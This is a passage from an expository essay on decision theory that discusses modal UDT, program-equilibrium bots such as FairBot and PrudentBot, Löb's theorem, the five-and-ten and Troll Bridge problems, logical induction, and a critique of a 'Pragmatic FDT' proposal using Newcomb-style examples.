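4. If no outcomes are left, perform a default act.

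No real program can carry out step 2 in general, because no mechanical procedure can always establish that a proof doesn't exist. Soares and Fallenstein offer the algorithm as a definition of the best act, not as something to run.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the search begins with $1,001,000, the payoff for defecting alone. PA can prove that the twins act alike, so any proof that an action leads to this payoff would be spurious. The search then moves to $1,000,000. PA proves "if A cooperates, the payoff is $1,000,000", and the agent cooperates.

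The word "honest" is needed because an "if–then" sentence in PA is true whenever its "if" part is false. If PA could prove that A doesn't cooperate, it could also prove that cooperating yields $1,001,000. But an agent that found this proof would cooperate, so PA would have proved something false. Assuming that PA is sound (it proves only truths), there is no such proof. Soares and Fallenstein report that an agent that applies the algorithm to itself always gets the best outcome it can provably attain.

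### Two predictors in Newcomb's problem

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* writes Newcomb's problem as a few lines of code. This world program runs the agent's program twice, once to decide whether to fill box B and once to pay out the contents of the boxes the agent takes. From this code alone, PA proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Modal UDT first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000 and finds none. It then finds the proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and takes one box, which is FDT's verdict, reached without a graph.

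Now suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if PA proves that the agent will take one box, without ever running the agent's program. If there were such a proof, PA would also prove "if the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is $1,001,000", because the "if" part would be provably false. The agent looks for proofs about that outcome first, so it would take both boxes, and PA would have proved a falsehood. Hence, if PA is sound, there is no proof that the agent takes one box, and B is empty.

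Researchers wrote a program to evaluate modal UDT and found that in this case the agent performs its default act, whatever that is. They had earlier thought they had proved a different result by hand, and found the mistake only when the program's output contradicted that result.

| Predictor's method | Modal UDT's act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| runs the agent's program | one box | $1,000,000 |
| searches PA for a proof of one-boxing | the default | $0 if the default is one box, $1,000 if it is two |

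A commenter quoted earlier expected FDT to give the same advice whether the predictor analyses the agent's brain or simulates it. Modal UDT does not do this. Against the second kind of predictor, its act depends on a default that the programmer chose arbitrarily.

### Cooperation between unlike programs

Proofs give better results when both parties use them. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Economists had already described a program for this setting, here called CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit CliqueBot, but it has the usual drawback of the "same text" standard, since two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other.

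FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is also safe from exploitation if PA is sound. The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if PA proves that the other will, so it might seem that both must defect.

They do cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P, where □P means "PA proves P". For example, if PA could prove "if PA proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the Riemann hypothesis is true", then PA would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, whether or not the hypothesis is true. This is surprising because □P → P looks like a harmless expression of trust in PA's own proofs.

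Suppose two different people each write a FairBot. Let *F* be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and *S* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □*F* → *S* and □*S* → *F*.
2. So PA proves that if □*F* and □*S* both hold, then *F* and *S* both hold.
3. A proof of "*F* and *S*" yields a proof of each half, so □(*F* and *S*) implies both □*F* and □*S*.
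4. Putting these together, PA proves □(*F* and *S*) → (*F* and *S*).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "*F* and *S*". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates.

The two programs need not be alike. They can be written in different languages, encode their proofs as numbers in different ways, or even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems have enough in common.

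FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and a second proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for the second proof in a slightly stronger system, PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

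In the earlier version of the twin dilemma, none of the four standards of sameness gave the desired choice against all four opponents. If PrudentBot replaces program A there, it cooperates with its exact copy and with the near copy that prefers coffee. It also cooperates with the rewritten copy if PA can prove that this copy makes the same choices. It defects against the constant cooperator. Barasz and colleagues prove a general result for "modal agents", programs whose choices depend only on what is provable about their opponents' behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents behave alike towards everyone, a modal agent treats them alike, however different their code is. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other even though they compute different functions.

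This is the strongest evidence that cooperation does not require a relation of sameness. But FairBot and PrudentBot follow fixed rules and never compare the value of their options. The outcome also depends as much on the rules as on the logical link. Suppose two programs each defect if they can prove their opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The five steps above, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", show that both defect. A decision theory would have to explain why an agent should look for proofs of cooperation.

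Barasz and colleagues are cautious about generalizing their results to all rational agents. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent agents will now cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, because their setup makes the exchange of source code artificially reliable and might require enormous computations.

### Proofs of limited length

PA has no limit on the length of its proofs, but an actual program must eventually stop searching. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch's FairBot*ₖ* examines proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. Two such programs both cooperate if *k* is large enough, and both defect if it is too small for any useful proof. Critch says he asked dozens of mathematicians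 and computer scientists to predict the outcome, and all of them at first gave either the wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one.

He extends the result to programs that are not identical. A program is fair in this sense if it cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates, where the limit on the proof's length grows with the length of the opponent's code. Under some technical conditions on the proof system, any two fair programs cooperate if both their limits are large enough.

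Critch also uses the result against CDT. Two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment, so neither printout can affect the other. By CDT's reasoning, each would do better to print "defect". But a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no opponent can get the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

A follower of CDT can accept all this. Like the principals in Oesterheld and colleagues' model, she may submit a FairBot because her opponent will read its code. Critch himself traces the benefit of cooperating to the moment when the opponent reads the code. The theorem doesn't establish whether she should evaluate a program or an act.

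### Taking five dollars instead of ten

False "if" parts cause more trouble for agents that search in other ways. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. A program, A, can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has its own source code and that of the world program, which pays whatever A takes. A searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A takes 5, the payoff is *x*, and if A takes 10, the payoff is *y*". If it finds one where *x* is greater than *y*, it takes 5, and otherwise it takes 10.

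With a long enough search, this program takes the $5. Let P be the sentence "if A takes 5, the payoff is 5, and if A takes 10, the payoff is 0". Suppose PA proves P. Then the program finds the proof and takes 5. The first half of P is true because the payoff is 5, and the second half is true because A doesn't take 10. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the program takes 5.

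Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help the program, because believing that $10 would bring it nothing makes it take $5, and taking $5 makes the belief true in PA's sense. Making it somewhat uncertain about whether its hardware works may not help either. An agent might always turn left because it expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, and so associates turning right with insanity.

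Modal UDT avoids being misled by conditionals with false antecedents about its own acts because it starts with the best outcome, but it does badly when it evaluates other agents. In Soares and Fallenstein's example, the acts High, Medium and Low yield 3, 2 and 1, and the agent is a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Medium, so it also proves "if it returns Medium, the outcome is 3". If modal UDT considers Medium before High, it identifies Medium as the best act. A decision theory should be able to identify what would have been better for an agent that chooses badly, and modal UDT can't do this reliably.

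A different remedy is to prefer short proofs. In the simple five-and-ten problem, the genuine proofs are very short, so an agent that looks at short proofs first takes the $10. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the genuine proofs become long if the world program is replaced with an equivalent one that is harder to predict, while a spurious proof can bypass the complicated code and stay short. So the agent can act differently on two descriptions of the same world, even though PA can prove them equivalent.

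A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested ignoring any conditional whose shortest proof refutes its "if" part. The reply was that someone could alter the formal system to make selected proofs longer, so correct behaviour would depend on the order in which the system lists its proofs. The indeterminacy objection therefore returns in another form. Although the agent no longer needs a standard for when two programs are the same, its verdict can depend on the notation used for the axioms.

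### The troll under the bridge

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* has a safeguard called the chicken rule, which does not depend on proof length. If the agent finds a proof that it won't perform some act, it immediately performs that act. A sound system therefore never proves that the agent won't perform an act, so no spurious conditional can rest on such a proof.

Another example, Sam Eisenstat's *Troll Bridge*, shows that agents that avoid the first kind of spurious proof can still reason strangely. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 0 and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10. The agent takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the bridge is safe.

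Let P now be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The agent can reason within PA as follows. Suppose that PA proves P and that the agent crosses anyway. It would cross only if PA had also proved a better payoff for crossing. The two proofs give incompatible payoffs for crossing, and since the agent does cross, PA must be inconsistent. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10. PA therefore proves □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and the agent does not cross.

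Staying is defensible for an agent that acts only on proof, because PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The agent's reason for staying is harder to defend, because it is certain that crossing would be disastrous, as though its decision could make arithmetic inconsistent. One commenter considered the argument sane, because an agent that crossed would have had to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent agent can do. The essay's author replied that one has to work out what a chess move would lead to before concluding that only a madman would play it.

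*Troll Bridge* compares the case to the smoking lesion, with inconsistency in place of the lesion, crossing in place of smoking, and the explosion in place of cancer. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of a hidden defect, just as an EDT agent refuses to smoke. On this diagnosis, searching for proofs amounts to a kind of EDT, because the agent adds "I cross" to its axioms and sees what follows, as it would with any other information. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use proofs to make FDT precise, since an FDT agent is supposed to hold the lesion fixed. Here, that would mean holding PA's consistency fixed while considering crossing, but nothing in the proof search makes the agent do so.

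Letting the agent weigh risks using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In a second version, the agent does this and follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it stays even if it would lose only 0.000001 in an explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing.

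### Probabilities for unproved claims

Agents need probabilities in any case, because when the predictor is right only 99% of the time, there is no proof that box B will be full if the agent takes one box. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and improves these probabilities as it computes. These sentences include the twin prime conjecture and claims about the outputs of long computations and the algorithm's own probabilities.

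*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains logical induction using a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. The market is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Its prices come to reflect patterns in mathematical truths long before it could check those truths one by one.

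An agent can now ask how much it should expect to receive given that its program returns a certain act, even though the program's output is a mathematical fact. Yudkowsky and Soares lacked such probabilities when they mentioned an evidential version of FDT. The remaining difficulty is with acts the agent is nearly sure it won't perform. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If A has probability 0, this is 0/0, and if A has a tiny probability, very little ensures that the result is reasonable.

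*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how badly this can go in the five-and-ten problem. Imagine a trader who begins with most of the market's wealth. She bets that the payoff will be low if the agent takes the $10, on terms that cancel the bet if it doesn't. Her bets set the price, so the agent expects little from the $10 and takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are then cancelled, the trader loses nothing, and she can do the same in the next round. The market satisfies the criterion for a logical inductor, and the agent never learns that the $10 was worth having. (In so simple a case, one could add a rule that gives proven sentences probability 1, but the agent was supposed to manage where proofs are out of reach.)

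The agent could force itself to try every act occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It then learns that the $10 is worth more. But when somebody predicts the agent, it learns the wrong lesson from these experiments, according to FDT. Suppose that it keeps whichever bill it takes and receives another $1,000 if a predictor expected it to take the $5. The predictor knows no more than the agent does, so she can't foresee the experiments either. In those rounds her prediction is the same whichever bill the agent takes, so taking the $10 earns it $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time, she comes to expect this, and it ends up with about $10 a round instead of about $1,005.

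Unpredictable experiments resemble the coin tosses that could test a causal graph for Newcomb's problem. They measure the effect of an act when nothing in the agent's reasoning led to it, so an agent that learns from them will behave as CDT recommends. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read her source code. A single random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it, but she wouldn't get the job if she were disposed to steal. Without experiments, the agent's expectations about acts it avoids can be arbitrary, but with them it learns the effect of acting at random when it needs to know the effect of being disposed to act that way.

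*Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an experimenting agent based on logical induction would have trouble at the bridge. It might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the argument from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) apply probabilities to the related question of when an agent keeps its properties over time. Earlier work on this question required an agent to prove that its actions met certain criteria, which made Löb's theorem a serious obstacle. *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for several versions of UDT that maximise expected utility instead. If these results hold up, Löb's theorem is less of an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities than for those that require proof. However, trusting one's future decisions is a different problem from working out what would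 have followed from an act one won't perform.

### From the physical world to the world program

In his comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski cites modal UDT as a toy model that lends some credibility to FDT. Its agent is deterministic and performs only one act, but what it can and cannot prove gives it a well-defined set of possibilities to compare. He also mentions a model based on single-player games, in which an agent makes a series of moves. He concedes that calling these models examples of FDT is a little awkward. The name sometimes refers to a family of theories, but also to a specific one that uses graphs of functions, and modal UDT has no such graph.

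The models provide a partial answer to the indeterminacy objection. Suppose the world program contains the predictor's simulation as a separate program B, written in a different language from A. The agent needs no standard of sameness to handle B. If PA proves that B returns whatever A returns, the agent can work out what is in the box. If B uses the second engineer's manual and returns the opposite, PA can prove that too, and the box is full in the same cases as before. The reply that only dependence matters, not sameness of function, therefore becomes a precise claim about what PA proves.

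This approach also weakens the objection from surplus mappings. Someone may be able to label a rock's states so that they match the steps of A, but the labels aren't part of the world program. If that program determines the rock's behaviour without mentioning A, PA proves the same things about the rock whichever act the agent considers.

All this presupposes a world program. In the code for Newcomb's problem, the line that fills box B calls A, so whoever wrote that line had already decided that the predictor runs the agent's algorithm. If the line called the algorithm B instead, the programmer would have decided that the predictor's equipment computes B. An artificial agent may have access to its own source code, but it still needs grounds for saying that its hardware runs that code, and a human being has no source code to consult. If a device like Shagrir's settled the agent's choice, one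 programmer could describe it as AND and another as OR, and no proof in PA could settle which description was correct.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. We can easily say which act would be best in the five-and-ten problem because we look at it from outside and can imagine putting different agents into it. This requires us to have already divided the world into an agent and an environment where other agents could take its place, which they say is "most of the work". Modal UDT takes this division as given, and the dispute over MacAskill's two calculators is about how to make it.

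## Replacing sameness with a test the agent can carry out

Few agents have a world program in which to search for proofs, but people have ordinary ways of finding out whether two devices do the same job. Pragmatic FDT, a version of the theory from July 2026, relies on these. Its author, responding to MacAskill, Schwarz and the June 2026 essay, accepts that FDT as usually stated needs impossible suppositions and an undefined notion of sameness, but regards these as faults in how people have formulated the idea. Under Pragmatic FDT, an agent counts a process in the world as tied to her decision only if she can find a match between the two, check it, and gain by acting on it. The theory uses this test in place of a definition of when two algorithms are the same.

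### The four steps

The agent decides as follows:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is the baseline.
2. Search for processes in the world that match her own decision process under some relabelling.
3. For each match, find the policy that would be best if the matching process followed it too. Then work out that policy's expected utility, given the probability that the match is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT assumes and takes no notice of her policy.
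4. If the best of these policies has a higher expected utility than the baseline, follow it. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

A policy here is a function from inputs to outputs, so it can prescribe different acts in different circumstances. The author calls a match "exploitable" if it leads to a policy that beats the baseline. The author uses CDT as the baseline because people agree about its verdicts more often than about EDT's.

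A match is an isomorphism between two functions. Let *f* be the agent's function and *g* the function that the other process computes. Let φ be an invertible relabelling that pairs inputs of *f* with inputs of *g*, and outputs of *f* with outputs of *g*. The functions are isomorphic if, for every input *x* that φ covers,

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*)).

In other words, relabelling the input and then applying *g* gives the same result as applying *f* and then relabelling the output. For MacAskill's two calculators, φ leaves each input unchanged and reverses the sign of each output. Given 6288 + 1048, the ordinary calculator displays 7336. φ turns this into −7336, which is what the foreign calculator displays. The two calculators are therefore isomorphic, whatever the foreigners mean by a minus sign.

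The relabelling φ can group many physical states together, since no two displays of "4" have their atoms in exactly the same places. It can also leave out inputs, such as a key that only one of the calculators has. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against her copy, the two think alike in every detail, but she only needs to know that both will cooperate or both will defect.

### How to check a match

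The author lists ordinary methods for checking matches, roughly from the cheapest and most certain to the most expensive and least certain.

| Possible match | Grounds for accepting it |
|---|---|
| a near-exact copy or faithful simulation | the correspondence is plain and hardly needs checking |
| the same code on another machine | the code is identical, though overflow, timing or hardware faults could make the results differ |
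| different code for the same task | for example, two chess engines always pick the same move |
| a process that agrees over a narrow range | for example, two negotiators from one culture react alike to a very low offer |
| a process with unknown internals | testers feed both processes many inputs, try hard to make them differ, and fail |
| someone who claims to predict choices | her record survives scrutiny, including randomised trials |

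These methods mostly check whether algorithms compute the same function, at least over some range of inputs, even if their code differs. A comment on *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* likewise says that any decision theory should recognise functionally equivalent algorithms even if they work differently.

Testing from outside can give fairly strong evidence. If two processes agree on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs, a tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way. But the decision problem at hand may be one of the inputs on which they disagree, particularly if it is unusual.

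### Newcomb's problem

Suppose that CDT gives box B an even chance of being full. The baseline is then to take both boxes, for an expected 501,000. Let *c* be the probability that the match between agent and predictor is real, and suppose that a real match is perfect. One-boxing is worth

*c* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *c*) × 500,000 = 500,000 + 500,000 × *c*,

which beats the baseline whenever *c* is greater than 0.002, or one in 500.

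So the agent should take both boxes only if she is nearly certain that there is no match. This matters when the predictor looks for a gene that correlates with two-boxing. The author recommends two-boxing in that case because none of the listed methods could establish a match between a decision and a gene. That is reasonable if the agent knows that the predictor looks only at genes. If she merely suspects it, the probability of a match may still be well above one in 500 after she fails to find one.

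The threshold is twice the one we found earlier for a predictor who might be simulating the agent. The reason is that pragmatic FDT allows for the chance that the match is unreal when it evaluates one-boxing, but makes no allowance for the chance that the match is real when it evaluates the baseline. If the match is real, two-boxing yields 1,000 and not 501,000. The threshold consequently depends on *q*, the probability that CDT gives to B's being full:

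*c* > 0.001 / (1 − *q*).

When *q* is 0.9, the agent one-boxes only if the probability of a match is above 0.01. When *q* is 0.999 or more, she takes both boxes however probable the match is. So an agent who is convinced that the predictor expects her to one-box will take both boxes, even if she is certain that it has simulated her perfectly. She will then find B empty.

The fault is plainer in a case Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described in 2021, in which a follower of CDT voluntarily accepts a bet that loses money on average. In one bet of this kind, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has modelled the buyer, predicts correctly 75% of the time, and has put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. A buyer who follows CDT and gives each box a 50% chance of holding the money expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying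 either one. But whichever box the buyer chooses holds the money only 25% of the time, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents.

Taken literally, Pragmatic FDT also buys a box. Even if the buyer is certain of the match, the best policy it offers is to buy nothing, which earns $0 and doesn't beat the baseline's supposed $0.50. The author cites Oesterheld and Conitzer's result to show that followers of CDT can't believe in reliable predictors of themselves, yet the first step uses CDT's own estimate of how well its act will do.

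A simple repair is for the agent to evaluate the act CDT recommends with the same probabilities it uses for the other acts, including the probability that the match is real. The buyer then keeps her money, and the threshold in Newcomb's problem returns to 0.001 whatever *q* is.

### Four predictors

MacAskill objected that FDT's verdict changes suddenly as a predictor becomes more sophisticated. Pragmatic FDT replies that the verdict can switch several times, in both directions, and that each switch occurs where an exploitable match appears or changes.

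| Predictor | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| goes by nationality | two boxes | the agent's policy doesn't determine her nationality |
| a shrewd person with good instincts | usually two boxes | the connection is real, but instinct is limited |
| simulates the agent | one box | the simulation follows the agent's policy |
| simulates an agent who can tell when she is in a simulation | one box if simulated, two if real | the simulation's choice fills B, and the real agent then takes everything |

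On this account, Scots who one-box against the first predictor overestimate its abilities. Once they realise this, they can take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. An English player could benefit from faking a Scottish accent only if the accent changed the prediction, in which case the predictor would be using accent instead of nationality.

The verdict about the shrewd person doesn't follow from the four steps with the usual payoffs. Suppose she reads the agent's real intention only 5% of the time and otherwise fills B half the time. One-boxing is then worth 525,000, compared with 501,000 for the baseline, so the agent should take one box. The author's verdict would make sense if she reacted to how sincere the agent seemed, which the agent could fake. But her prediction would then match the agent's manner rather than its choice of boxes.

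In the last case, the agent needs to be extremely good at recognising simulations. Let *e* be the probability that a simulated agent thinks she is real, and suppose that the real agent never makes the opposite mistake. The double policy is worth

1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × *e*,

so it beats plain one-boxing only if *e* is below 0.001. An agent who recognised 99 simulations in 100 would do better to take one box everywhere.

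### Choosing matches by what they pay

The author also uses the requirement that a match be exploitable to answer MacAskill's example of a US economy that happens to mirror the agent's algorithm. To exploit such a match, the agent would have to understand its inputs and outputs, and how a change in her policy would affect the world. Nobody has proposed a plausible match of this kind or given a reason to think one exists.

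This is good practical advice, but an agent who maximizes expected utility can't easily ignore a match merely because it is far-fetched. If an act costs $1,000 and a corresponding change in the economy would be worth a trillion dollars to her, a probability above one in a billion is enough to justify the act. She can reply that for every relabelling on which her act helps the economy, there is a reversed one on which it does harm, and that she has no evidence for either. The two possibilities then cancel out, if she considers them together.

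The four steps consider matches one at a time, which can lead the agent to choose a worse option. Suppose she is deciding whether to give $1,000 to charity. There is a 1% chance that a benefactor has simulated her and will pay her $1,000,000 if the simulation gives. There is also a 1% chance that a thief has simulated her and will steal $1,000,000 if the simulation gives. Otherwise, nothing happens. Her baseline is to keep the money, which is worth 0. If she considers only the first match, giving is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, which beats the baseline. If she considers only the second, her best policy is to keep the money, which is already her baseline, so that match isn't exploitable and she ignores it. She therefore gives, even though giving is worth −1,000 when both matches are counted.

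The agent ignores unwelcome matches. This isn't quite wishful thinking, since she never considers a match more probable because it would benefit her. She could avoid the mistake by considering every match at once, each with its own probability, but then the baseline would have no special role, and she would be using ordinary FDT with probabilities for different graphs.

Extortion raises a similar problem. The author says that when others use predictions to extort the agent, she declines to act on the match and falls back on CDT. Suppose an extortionist has simulated her and will destroy $1,000,000 of her property unless the simulation pays him $1,000. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in Newcomb's problem gives the payoffs of this case, with paying in place of one-boxing. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which option has the highest expected utility, so the four steps recommend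 paying here if they recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

In another of the author's examples, the outcome differs because the extortionist must decide whether to attack. He can encrypt a company's data and demand $100, but he loses something if the company refuses, so he first predicts what it will do. He therefore almost never attacks a company that would refuse. So the agent should pay if the match covers only the extortionist's decision to carry out his threat, and refuse if it also covers his decision to make the threat. She still has to find out which parts of his reasoning depend on her.

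### What a successful check establishes

An isomorphism can hold between things that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose an agent faces four games, cooperates in the first and third, and defects in the second and fourth. On her street, people must park on the left on odd dates and on the right on even ones. If φ maps each game to the date with the same number, cooperation to the left side, and defection to the right, then the parking rule for those dates is isomorphic to her function. But nobody thinks that if she had defected in the third game, people would have parked on the right on the third of the month.

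An isomorphism guarantees only that *g* matches the function the agent actually has. But in the third step of pragmatic FDT, she evaluates a new policy, *f*\*, on the assumption that the matching process would then compute φ ∘ *f*\* ∘ φ⁻¹, the relabelled version of *f*\*. So the probability that a match is "real" has to be the probability not just that the two functions are isomorphic, but that they would *still* be isomorphic if hers were different, which is a claim about subjunctive dependence.

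The author recognises that adopting a match amounts to an intervention that sets the agent's function and its relabelled counterpart together. To avoid contradictions, the agent keeps to fixed standards and doesn't pursue the supposition further, much as a follower of CDT cuts an act from its causes and doesn't ask how it could have come about. These restrictions may keep the agent from proving absurdities, but they give it no reason to set one counterpart and not another.

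jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, argues that no such reason is available. She considers suppositions that a program does something on a given input that it does not in fact do. In her view, asking what would follow from them isn't a well-posed problem, and FDT is ill-defined because it relies on them. Her target is the equation in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, not pragmatic FDT. But if the agent is a program with a fixed function, the third step also asks what would happen if that program computed something else.

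The checks help with part of this problem. A randomised trial like the one described earlier, which changes players' programs before the prediction, would distinguish a simulator from a gene-reader. But someone who follows CDT can accept the result and still take both boxes, and the same trial would be evidence against a match between independently built twins.

The author rejects the match with the gene because accepting it would require seeing the gene change with the agent's decision. By that standard, an agent should also reject the match with a distant twin. If agreement across many tests is enough, the twin passes, but that agreement doesn't show whether the twin would have followed a different policy.

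A defender could answer that agreement across many inputs already separates the twin from the gene. If someone puts $2,000,000 in the transparent box, nearly everyone takes both boxes, but their genes stay the same. A gene doesn't respond to the problem, so it can't match a function that does. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, and it doesn't assume dependence. But the match has to cover a suitable range of problems. The author allows partial matches, and on a single problem any process with two possible results matches the agent's choice under one of the two ways of labelling those results. Somebody has to choose the range, just as somebody had to choose the family of games that distinguished the near copy from the constant cooperator.

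One commenter in the debate over the June 2026 essay thought that such difficulties came from the world, not from FDT. It may be hard to estimate how closely your decision to vote is correlated with other people's, but the rule is easy to state. In the commenter's example, you should vote if your influence on similar voters is at least 0.02. The comparison works if evidence could reveal this "influence". An election survey can measure how often similar people vote alike, but this is a correlation, and FDT ignores correlations without dependence.

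The agent also can't settle the matter by asking which policy earns more, because the answer depends on whether the match is real in the sense that the third step requires. DiGiovanni argues more generally that one can't choose a decision theory just by asking which performs best, because every precise version of "performing better" is incomplete, is a poor proxy for what we care about, or relies on assumptions that aren't about performance. In Newcomb's problem, the assumption is about what to hold fixed.

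### Agents that search differently

Pragmatic FDT accepts as legitimate that agents who are better or worse at finding matches will make different decisions. An agent who finds no match follows CDT, even if a useful match exists. She can't assume that she would have found any match that existed. For example, a predictor might simulate her, and so create a match, if and only if her search would miss it. The paper mentions two other traps, in which finding a match would amount to proving one's own consistency or proving that one will take an inferior act.

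Other theories also allow for differences in ability. Two doctors with different training may reasonably prescribe different drugs, and we can still say that one drug would have been better. The same is true of two agents who disagree about whether a predictor ran a simulation. But if they agree on every physical fact and differ only in which relabellings they tried, it is less clear what either of them has missed. The four steps also set no minimum for the search, so an agent who gives up at once and always follows CDT still satisfies them.

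In the twin dilemma, the searches can affect each other. Suppose one twin finds the match and cooperates, while the other, whose search procedure is slightly worse, finds nothing and defects. The first twin gets nothing and the second gets $1,001,000. The first twin's match wasn't real, because the second twin didn't find it. Each twin therefore has to estimate how well the other can search before deciding whether they match.

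The author cites programs that cooperate after reading each other's code as evidence that such links can be made precise without a theory of sameness. But transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, calls the results of this work disappointing because PrudentBot has an odd form and modal UDT behaves oddly.

The author also admits that a predictor could defeat pragmatic FDT by basing the payoff on the rule itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a blue button, and the predictor pays $1,000,000 only if she presses the button her rule ranks second. She presses the button her rule ranks first, so she gets nothing.

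A predictor could do this to a follower of CDT just as easily. In the discussion of the June 2026 essay, one participant imagined a government that tortured everyone who thought FDT was correct. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that people who construct scenarios against FDT overlook this symmetry and would never hold other ways of making decisions to the same standard. This reply answers the example of the predictor with the buttons, because anyone who follows a rule and always presses its first choice will lose to her. Someone who ignored all such rules and tossed a coin would win half the time.
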